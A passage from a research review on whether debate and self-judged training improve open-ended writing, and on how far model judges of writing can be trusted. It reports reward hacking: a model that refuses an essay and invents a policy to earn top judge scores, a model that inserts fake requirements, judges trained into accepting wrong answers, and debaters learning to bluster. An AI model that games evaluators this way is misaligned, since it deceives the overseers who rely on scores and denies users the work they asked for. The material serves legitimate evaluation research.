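Li, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the same training improves a model's answers to general instructions. They fine-tuned two chat models, Vicuna 7B and WizardLM 7B, on the debate statements alone. GPT-4 then compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 218 varied instructions with the original model's answers.

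With one argument per side, the trained Vicuna won 98 comparisons, tied 70 and lost 50. The paper lists this as a "win rate" of 1.220, which is easy to misread. It is one plus the net share of wins:

1 + (98 − 50) / 218 = 1.220

A score of 1 means wins and losses are equal, and the maximum is 2. The trained model won 45% of the comparisons outright, or 61% if each tie counts as half a win. Vicuna scored 1.257 with three arguments per side. WizardLM scored 1.372 with one argument and 1.339 with three.

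The paper's figures for Vicuna are mixed, although it reports improvement on every measure. The one-argument version rose from 73.1% to 79.7% on AlpacaEval but fell from 6.07 to 5.90 on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions and so is closer to dialogue. The three-argument version rose slightly to 6.13 on MT-Bench, but its average on four multiple-choice tests fell slightly. Only the WizardLM models improved on all the measures.

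This check didn't include a model trained on the statements written without debate, so it can't separate the effect of debate from that of further training on GPT-3.5's prose. The trained models may simply have learned to write fuller answers, which GPT-4 was instructed to value. The gains also transferred from one kind of open-ended text to another, so they aren't evidence that a model trained on debates about mathematics would write better.

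### Debating how to improve an answer

Developers can also use debate to correct the example answers for ordinary instruction training. DebateGPT (Subramaniam, Torralba and Li, 2024) was an early attempt. *ACC-Debate* (2024) describes it as using debate to produce better fine-tuning data for a model that answers on its own. *CoEvol* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) left DebateGPT out of its comparisons because DebateGPT's code and data were unavailable and its paper gave incomplete prompts.

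Their own method starts with an instruction and an existing answer. One debater argues that the answer is accurate and another argues that it isn't. Each then assesses the other's case. An adviser condenses the debate into at most three suggestions, an editor rewrites the answer, and a judge compares the new version with the old one, presented in both orders. If the new version wins, it goes through the process again, up to three times. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 played all five roles.

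Li, Tan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 9,000 answers and then repeated the training with parts of the process removed. AlpacaEval scores are the percentage of wins against a reference model, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Source of the training answers | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data set | 8.3 | 2.28 |
| Editor alone | 26.2 | 4.05 |
| Adviser and editor | 30.2 | 4.09 |
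| Debate, adviser and editor | 38.3 | 4.17 |
| Full process, with judge and repeats | 43.6 | 4.32 |

About half of the 35-point gain on AlpacaEval came from using a stronger teacher, GPT-3.5, to write the answers without any discussion. Adding debate contributed 8 points. On MT-Bench, debate contributed only 0.08 of the 2.04-point gain. Without the middle rows, readers could easily have credited debate with the whole improvement.

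Even the 8 points may be partly due to length. Rewriting made the answers considerably longer, mostly by adding details and explanations, and Li, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people and models tend to prefer longer text. Their control also doesn't test whether the same number of extra messages would have helped without opposing debaters.

Extra detail can make an answer less accurate. Li, Tan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the largest star in the galaxy, and both the baseline and the trained model name VY Canis Majoris. The trained model adds that if the Sun were a small grape, the star would be a basketball. The paper presents this comparison as making the answer more helpful, but it is badly wrong. Astronomers estimate the star's diameter at more than a thousand times the Sun's, so at that scale the star would be roughly 20 metres across. A critic that repeatedly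 prompts for vivid detail can encourage this kind of error, and a judge that scores detailed answers higher may reward it.

The method also works on conversations with several turns. Starting from 6,000 conversations already selected for quality, it raised a Mistral 7B model's AlpacaEval score from 80.1% to 83.5% with GPT-3.5 in the debate, and to 89.8% with the open model Mixtral. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.03 to 7.16 and 7.22, respectively. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to debate training for dialogue. The result is encouraging, but the runs were not compared with a version without debate, so the gains could again come mostly from the editor.

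Two projects from 2025 cover narrower kinds of text. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to debate better, so its gains may not carry over to other writing. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had models criticise one another's reasoning to find unsafe behaviour, and stored the lessons in a memory. Unsafe outputs fell with debate, and further with the memory. This suggests that debate can help with safety responses, though a model can also produce fewer unsafe outputs by refusing more often, without giving better advice.

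### When discussion makes the text worse

Training on the last draft of a debate makes sense only if that draft is better than the first, and studies that run discussions without training show that the last draft is often no better.

Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, gave groups of models expert roles and had them discuss six kinds of task, including summarisation, translation and paraphrasing. The groups did better than a single model on complex reasoning but worse on translation. Longer discussions lowered performance on every task except one that required strategic reasoning. In summarisation, agents that wrote at length tended to dominate the decision.

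Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied this decline, which they call problem drift, in more detail. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B discussed each item for seven turns, and the researchers scored the group's current answer after every turn. If M(r) is the score after turn r, the change during that turn is

M(r) − M(r−1)

and a discussion has drifted when these changes add up to a loss over several turns. At some point, 75% to 89% of discussions about generated text drifted, compared with 7% to 16% of those about reasoning and knowledge questions.

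Much of this gap may come from the scoring. A multiple-choice score changes only when the group switches answers. For generated text, the researchers used BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference, and almost any rewording changes the score slightly. A good translation can also lose marks for differing from the reference. The table uses a more informative measure, comparing how many answers improved with how many got worse, for the three generative tasks and three sets of questions with definite answers.

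| Task | Better after seven turns (%) | Worse after seven turns (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 13.2 | 69.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 26.5 | 69.5 |
| News summaries | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.1 | 8.7 |

After discussion, more than five translations got worse for every one that improved. For summaries the ratio was 1.4 to 1, no worse than for several of the question sets. Discussion seems to be particularly harmful to translations, where a competent first draft leaves little to improve. The evidence that it is particularly harmful to summaries is much weaker, although Liu and colleagues' summaries also scored lower after their models debated them.

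Eight people examined 170 of the drifting discussions. The most common fault was lack of progress, in 60 cases, followed by poor feedback in 45 and lack of clarity in 43. They found none of the listed faults in 29 cases. In 99% of discussions the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of the conversation came after that agreement. They kept suggesting small changes, many of which made the text worse.

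Neither study updated the model's weights, so neither tests debate training. But a developer who trained on their final drafts would sometimes be teaching the model to write worse translations. Stopping early would avoid some of the damage, and Li, Chen and colleagues gained nothing from a third round. The judge in *CoEvol* also discards any rewrite that fails to beat the previous version, but this safeguard depends on [how well the judge can tell](#) which version is better.

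### Training a critic alongside the writer

*RLAC* comes closest to the win-or-lose reward of judged debate. One model writes a biography, and a critic picks a claim that is likely to be false. An outside checker compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim fails the check, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards.

Debate training raised the share of correct claims in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every claim, with no opponent, reached 86.7%, so the opponent added about two percentage points. Its larger benefit was that training needed 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. The checker used in training also produced the test scores, so the evaluation wasn't independent of the training.

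This is method transfer, but the text is only partly open-ended. The critic makes one accusation and the writer never replies. The reward does not depend on whether the biography reads well or includes the important facts.

Training other critics requires known correct answers. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that reads several proposed solutions and then answers the question itself. The critic receives a larger reward for a correct answer when most of the proposals were wrong. This reward can't be calculated for an essay, because an essay has no correct answer.

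*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic model for creative writing and research reports. A writer model produces a draft, the critic writes four critiques of it, and the writer revises the draft once under each. A 120-billion-parameter LLM judge scores each complete exchange from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. This score is the critic's reward under GRPO. The writer then trains by DPO to prefer its revisions to its first drafts, using only revisions that a judge preferred without seeing the critique. The writer and critic, both 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, take turns training for three rounds.

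Before training the writer, Kim and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. On WritingBench, a test of generative writing scored by a model, the first drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100. Revision had these effects:

| Feedback given to the writer | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
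| Trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

This is a better control than any in the 2024 studies. The writer had a second attempt in every case, so most of the improvement must have come from criticism specific to the draft. The result is good evidence that criticism of open-ended writing can contain information a model can use.

After training, the writer's first drafts scored 76.72, up 4.4 points. A writer whose 120-billion-parameter critic was not trained gained 3.1 points, so training the critic and keeping it up to date accounted for the other 1.3. In the main method, a larger model supplied the scores, but no larger model wrote any of the text. Every trained writer learned from revisions made with a critic's help, so the experiment doesn't show how much a writer would gain from training on the best of its own unaided revisions.

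In the study's human evaluation, three university students compared responses to 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with a trained critic to the original model on 42 prompts and the original on 3, with 5 ties. They also preferred that writer to the one trained with the large untrained critic, by 35 to 7, though the two writers' WritingBench scores differed by only about half a point. The sample is small, but the students judged the writing itself and played no part in training.

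This evidence supports method transfer for critique, but it doesn't show whether the method also transfers for judged debate, because here the critic and the writer succeed together. In DeepMind's mathematics experiments, Bob received more reward when Alice lost, and he learned to bluster. A critic in Kim and colleagues' method gains from inventing a fault only if the judge mistakes it for a real one and believes that the revision fixed it. In their preliminary tests, larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but on average the writers' revisions hardly improved, which is a reason to be careful about rewarding impressive criticism. The experiments covered neither dialogue nor critics rewarded for defeating the writer.

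## Whether other training on maths improves chat and writing

Apart from one small test on news summaries, nobody seems to have measured how a model writes after training on maths debates. Several groups have run the equivalent test for ordinary maths training, where the reward comes from checking answers against a key. Reinforcement learning on maths turned raw models into passable chat assistants, but it did little for the one instruction-trained model in a controlled comparison. Training on chat requests worked much better for both kinds of model.

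### From maths to conversation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. This base model had been through pretraining but not instruction training. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Two others learned by SFT to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, one with that model's long reasoning and one without it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

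| Test | Untrained | GRPO | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

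Both methods improved the model's maths, but SFT made it worse at everything else in the table. Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same difference between the two methods.

They measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on the last four tests by the average relative gain on maths. The GRPO model scores +29.3%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%, so the index exaggerates how widely the benefits spread. None of the four tests involves writing that a reader would judge. IFEval, for example, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so the SFT model's score of 2.3% probably means it had stopped giving readable answers.

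*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested maths-trained models on realistic chat requests and creative writing, using LLM judges to score the results. It concluded that reasoning skills learned from verifiable rewards do not generalise to open-ended tasks, but its tables allow a more favourable reading. The four models below all derive from Qwen2.5-7B. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100.

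| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat requests | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |
| The developer's own instruction training | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |

The maths-trained model scores lower than the chat-trained one on every test, and that is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a training method. But the maths-trained model gained 14 points on creative writing over the model it started from (first row), without training on any creative writing. Different teams trained these models with different data and prompts, so small gaps between them mean little.

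In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed most of those differences. They used one reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, and varied only which prompts they used and how they rewarded responses. The reward came either from an answer key or from a reward model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length.

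| Starting model | Prompts and reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Untrained | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| | Maths, answer key | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| | Maths, reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| | Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Untrained | 20.8 | 26.0 | 43.6 |
| | Maths, answer key | 23.3 | 27.2 | 46.8 |
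| | Maths, reward model | 29.9 | 31.4 | 47.8 |
| | Chat, reward model | 35.1 | 45.9 | 47.2 |

Maths training more than doubled the Qwen base model's Arena-Hard score. Some of that gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers, as in the debate experiments of Samanta and colleagues. The share of its Arena-Hard responses that hit the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% before training to 3.2% afterwards.

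The timing of the gains also suggests that the model was learning how to respond. After one pass through the maths problems, its MATH500 score had risen by four points, but its AlpacaEval score had fallen slightly, to 3.0, and it solved only 7.3% of a set of programming problems. After five passes, its AlpacaEval score was 27.2 and it solved 81.1% of the programming problems. AlpacaEval then improved by less than three more points over the remaining ten passes. Yin and colleagues attribute the spread in early scores mainly to how quickly each run learned the response format. They found that the gains on maths itself came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors.

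The Llama model could already act as an assistant before maths training, which added only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Chat training added 14 and 20 points on the same benchmarks, so the model had room to improve. Llama also learned less maths than Qwen and so had less to transfer, which complicates the comparison between them. Llama's result is still the better guide to debate training, which needs models that can already follow a debater's instructions.

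Maths training can also lower some of a finished chat model's chat scores. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained Qwen model further on maths, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score held steady. Training on chat and maths prompts together in one run, using the reward model, gave 54.0 on AlpacaEval and maths scores close to those from maths training alone.

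Transfer from chat to maths was much stronger. The chat-trained Qwen model did about as well on MATH500 as the maths-trained one, although only 4.4% of the chat training prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The maths-trained model did slightly better only on the hardest competition problems. If debate training behaves similarly, developers who want better writing should use debates about writing, and may get some of the reasoning gains as well.

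### Habits a model could reuse

In the most hopeful account of transfer, maths teaches a model to check its work and go back when something looks wrong, and the model then does the same with an essay. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these habits in models that reason at length before answering. Turning on this reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, from 20.9 to 67.3, but raised its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8.

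The researchers then used another model to label the steps in the reasoning. On maths, the models often checked their work and backtracked, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing tasks, the same models mostly planned, and rarely checked or revised a draft.

Models can be trained to reflect on and revise their writing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had a judge criticise a writer's drafts, rewrote the criticisms as the writer's own reflections, and trained Qwen3-8B on the results. They then used reinforcement learning that also rewarded useful revisions. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. A baseline that combined distillation with reinforcement learning reached 80.2, so perhaps a third of the gain came from the reflection and revision.

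Bhaskar and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded models for reasoning before answering chat requests. Their best model learned to list a request's constraints, group ideas and revisit earlier parts of its plan. It averaged 44.0 on three chat tests, compared with 35.8 for a model given the same training without reasoning.

Habits from maths training can also carry over to tasks where they aren't wanted. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email to a boss, with a title in double angle brackets. They counted the words in each output that the original model would have ranked lower. The GRPO model's output contained 14, including the brackets. The SFT model's output contained 158, many of them "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", as it deliberated over a simple request.

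On this account, a debate-trained model should write with fewer contradictions and unsupported claims, but only if it treats an essay as something to check. Debates on maths don't train it to do this, but debates about drafts would. The traces in *R2-Write*, which alternate between drafts and criticisms, look much like records of such debates.

### Drift and forgetting

Training can also make a model lose abilities it had before. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on maths, science questions and tool use, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When both did similarly well on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost some, with the sharpest loss on maths.

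The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had drifted from its starting point on the new task. As a formula, the drift is

average over prompts x of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL is the divergence between their output probabilities. In language models, the drift explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, where the researchers could train every version to completion, it explained 96%.

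The classifier experiment shows why the training method matters. The model had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. If the model sees a 4 and answers "4", it is already right, and reinforcement learning rewards that answer. SFT uses particular labels, which might teach the model to answer "0" or "8" instead, changing its behaviour for no benefit. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels required the least change, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

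They also tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from learning from wrong answers, and it doesn't seem to. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A DPO-like method that learned from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, which the model had not written, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

Huan and colleagues measured the same kind of drift after maths training. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after GRPO and 0.283 after SFT on short solutions.

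Based on these findings, debate training with GRPO, which Srivastava and colleagues used, should do less harm to a model's writing than SFT on another model's solutions. SFT or DPO on a model's own debates, which Samanta and colleagues used, should fall somewhere in between, because the solutions start close to what the model would have written but stay fixed while the model changes. No one has measured this. GRPO can still damage a model, since some of Srivastava's small models collapsed almost completely.

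Low drift predicts only that a model will keep the writing ability it had. If debate training left a model's prose unchanged, that would be a good result for safety but not evidence of transfer.

### Training on open-ended requests without debate

Developers can also train a model without maths, by having it judge its own open-ended answers. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B as both writer and judge. The model votes on which answer is better, so the answers don't need to match as they do in consensus debate.

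Suppose the model writes four replies to the earlier question about how to resign. It judges each of the six possible pairs four times, swapping the order half the time because judges tend to favour one position. Each reply's reward is its share of the 24 verdicts, so if the replies win 10, 7, 5 and 2, their rewards are 0.42, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.08. GRPO then uses these rewards as it would use scores on a maths problem.

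The second reward trains the judge. A verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. If the first reply beats the second in three of their four comparisons, those three verdicts earn +1 and the fourth earns −1. The judge therefore learns to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. If it usually favours replies that open confidently, the reward will penalise the occasional verdict that correctly prefers the other reply.

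Ou and colleagues also had to stop the answers from getting longer. They counted a comparison only if the two replies differed in length by less than about 20%, and gave a shorter winner more credit. Summaries stayed at around 600 tokens with this rule, but without it the average passed 1,000 within a few training steps.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The two middle rows show results when Ou and colleagues removed one of the rewards. The last two rows show results for their versions of earlier methods in which a model also judges its own answers.

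| Training of Qwen3-8B | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 52.37 |
| SERL | 59.90 |
| Without the judge's reward | 54.50 |
| Without the writer's reward | 51.47 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73 |
| Online DPO | 54.07 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the judge wasn't trained, which is encouraging for debate because it also aims to improve writing by improving the judge's verdicts. The result for stories is less impressive. GPT-4o preferred the SERL model's stories to the original model's 61.5% of the time, but the new stories were also about a fifth longer. SERL's stories tied with those from online DPO, which has no separate reward for judging, winning 50.5% of the time.

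The experiment was also short, with the reported improvement taking 48 steps. Pairwise comparison sped up reward hacking in DeepMind's maths experiments, so SERL's judge might become unreliable in a longer run.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, dispense with the judge. One model proposes a question and a hint, and a second answers with and without the hint. The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the second model's opinion of its own unaided answer:

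δ = average over tokens of [ log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint) ]

Each probability also depends on the tokens already written. If the hint lowers the typical probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. The second model then trains by DPO to prefer its hinted answer to its unaided one. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 on AIME 2025. But δ measures only whether a hint changed the answer, and a misleading hint changes it too, so the method relies on hinted answers usually being better.

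*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a rubric for each request, and a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers against it. A rubric earns more reward if it leads the judge to score good answers above bad ones. To get examples of each without human labels, the method often treats the model's recent answers as good and its older ones as bad. This works while the model is improving. If the model gets worse, as Alice did when trained without an opponent, it will learn to write rubrics that favour the faults in its newer answers.

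The trained Qwen3-8B model averaged 69.3% on 12 tests, compared with 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 59.7% with a reward model. Only one of the 12, AlpacaEval, measures open-ended generation. The reward model's poor result is surprising because Yin and colleagues got their best chat scores with a reward model from the same family. *EvoLM* trained for 500 steps and Yin's team for 60 rounds, so the longer run may have given the model more chance to exploit the reward.

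Other projects have had the same problems. *SCOPE* (2026), in which one model sets open-ended tasks for another, also needed a length penalty to stop answers from getting longer. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as well from its own judgements as from those of much larger models. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes supervising a reward that the model wrote itself as the core unsolved problem.

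Debate on open-ended tasks would have to outperform these methods, not just an untrained model or one trained on maths. SERL already uses 24 verdicts for every four replies, and adding a critic would increase the computation needed for each verdict. Debate would therefore have to produce better writing than SERL does with the same amount of computation.

### How closely debate training resembles these methods

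Consensus debate with GRPO is the closest match to training on an answer key, because only the source of the answer differs, and Samanta and colleagues found that true labels worked little better than debate labels. It should therefore transfer to chat and writing about as well, which would mean a small gain at best for a model that already follows instructions.

In Yin's experiments, maths training shortened the Qwen model's typical AlpacaEval response from 668 tokens to about 440, without the brevity bonus that Srivastava and colleagues used. Adding that bonus could shorten essays and advice further.

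Judged debate on maths seems closer to Yin's runs with maths prompts and a reward model than to the runs with an answer key, because a model reads the whole response in both. Using the reward model instead of the answer key added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval for Qwen and 6.6 for Llama. But a reward model trained on human preferences responds to clarity and tone as well as correctness, while DeepMind's judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. Debate training might therefore produce less of that extra gain, or none.

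None of these methods rewards a model for attacking another model's work, so the analogy doesn't cover the critic in debate training. It is also unclear how the effects change with scale, because the largest model in the controlled experiments had 14 billion parameters.

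## How far model judges of writing can be trusted

LLM judges produced most of the writing scores in the last two sections, and in several of those experiments an LLM judge also supplied the training reward. If the training judge and the test judge share a weakness, a model that learns to exploit it will raise both its reward and its test score without writing better. In March 2026, researchers described a small model that scored near the top of a creative-writing benchmark by refusing to write.

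### A high score for a refusal

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before giving a score provide a better training reward. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that it had given to about 164,000 responses. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

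The small judges then provided the rewards for training three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO. At this stage, the gold-standard judge only scored the models' answers to 1,000 requests they hadn't trained on.

With the judges that didn't reason, the models' rewards climbed towards 9 while their gold-standard scores eventually fell, which is ordinary reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and neither a penalty for moving away from the original model nor giving the judge a rubric for each request prevented it.

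With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores also rose, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The training would have looked successful from the scores alone.

Liu and colleagues also read the outputs. One request was for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned essays, 350-word texts and questions about habits. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The model used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

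The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The table gives scores as percentages, adjusted for length and formatting. The second Llama model learned from a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge comparing pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
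| Llama-3.1-8B, judge scoring single responses | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The second Llama model did answer, but it also wrote extra requirements into its output that its own answer met and a rival's might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements.

Neither score is evidence of better writing. No human readers rated the outputs, but even readers with different tastes in prose would agree that a refusal and a made-up policy are not an essay. The result also weakens the DeepMind debate team's proposal to use a stronger judge, kept out of training, where no answer key exists. A model with 8 billion parameters fooled both gpt-oss-120b, which was far larger than the judge used in training, and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

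The small judges' test results didn't predict how training with them would turn out. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.86), but the two led to opposite results in training. The gold-standard judge's prompt already included an instruction to look for text written to win a high score, and rewriting the prompt to target this trick didn't help.

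The trick was less successful on Arena-Hard for the two Qwen models trained in the same way. It also took hundreds of steps to emerge, so short experiments, such as SERL's 48-step training, may have ended before anything like it could appear.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

In maths, researchers can measure a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with an answer key withheld from it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school word problems from GSM8K and then judge its own answers without access to the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program separately compared every final number with the correct one, and the results were never used in a prompt or a reward.

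Training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In one run, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The gap between pass rate p and accuracy a is

p − a = (1 − a) F − a M

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M is the share of right answers that it rejects. With a = 0.20, F = 0.91 and M = 0.04, the gap is 0.72. It can never exceed 1 − a, so a model that is usually right has little room to deceive. Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by making the model answer in a terse format without reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 0.09.

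Judges not used in training also made these errors. The table shows the percentage of the model's wrong answers that each judge accepted in that run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| All three families agreeing | 44 | 55 |

Using the three-family panel as the reward made the problem worse. The panel then accepted 73% of wrong answers, and a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%. Judges that look for the same signs of a good answer miss the same errors, so adding more of them gives limited protection.

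When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On programming tasks, the same method made a weaker judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

This remedy seems unlikely to work for writing. A judge could write its own story first, but the story it is judging could differ from its own without either being bad. Arena-Hard's prompt for technical requests already has GPT-4.1 write its own answer before judging, and the second Llama model still scored 86.2% on those requests. Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended text might commit to a rubric instead, but leaves testing this to future work.

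### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

A judge used in training has to grade a model that keeps changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on responses from older models and tested them on responses from newer ones. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong response from the same model. The judge saw the pair in both orders and scored only if it picked the right response both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

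On olympiad maths, the nine trained judges scored between 0.9 and 6.2 points lower on the newer models' responses than on the older models'. Singh and colleagues report in their appendix that the same base models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points before any training as judges, so much of the drop probably occurred because the newer models' mistakes were harder to spot. They instead interpret it as a failure to generalise.

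Retraining gives clearer evidence that judges go out of date. Judges trained on newer responses did better on those responses than judges trained on older ones, by 0.3 to 7.6 points (about four on average).

Unfamiliar questions caused larger losses, with judges scoring up to 10.2 points lower on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training. The judge with the largest loss was trained from a base model that had done equally well on both sets, so it seems to have learned a good deal about particular questions and less about judging in general. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the losses were at most 4.5 points.

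None of these tests involved prose, but performance on new questions matters there because nearly every request for writing is one. In the DeepMind experiments, learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. If skill at judging carries over less well than skill at persuasion, a trained judge would be at a disadvantage on new requests, which are the ones developers need it for.

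### Order, length and familiar prose

Model judges of writing make many mistakes even when no model is exploiting them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with those of human experts. On pairs of creative texts, the judges matched the human preference 58% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A rubric raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but made no difference on creative writing.

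Some judges responded mainly to the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts in each creative-writing pair, Kimi-K2.6's verdicts conflicted on 10.6% of the pairs, GPT-5.2's on 46.0% and GPT-4o-mini's on 78.7%. Random choices would conflict on half. Developers can cancel this bias by asking for a verdict in both orders, but conflicting verdicts don't show which text is better.

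A model judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In a 30-pair test in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, an LLM judge gave the same verdict on creative quality for 83% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped. It agreed with the human reviewer on only 40% of pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement was 63% on whether the text had followed its instructions.

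Model judges can miss that a long response fails to answer the question. One user in Chen's data asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but devoted only a few sentences to orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' errors, though, since their accuracy on creative writing did not fall as the texts got longer.

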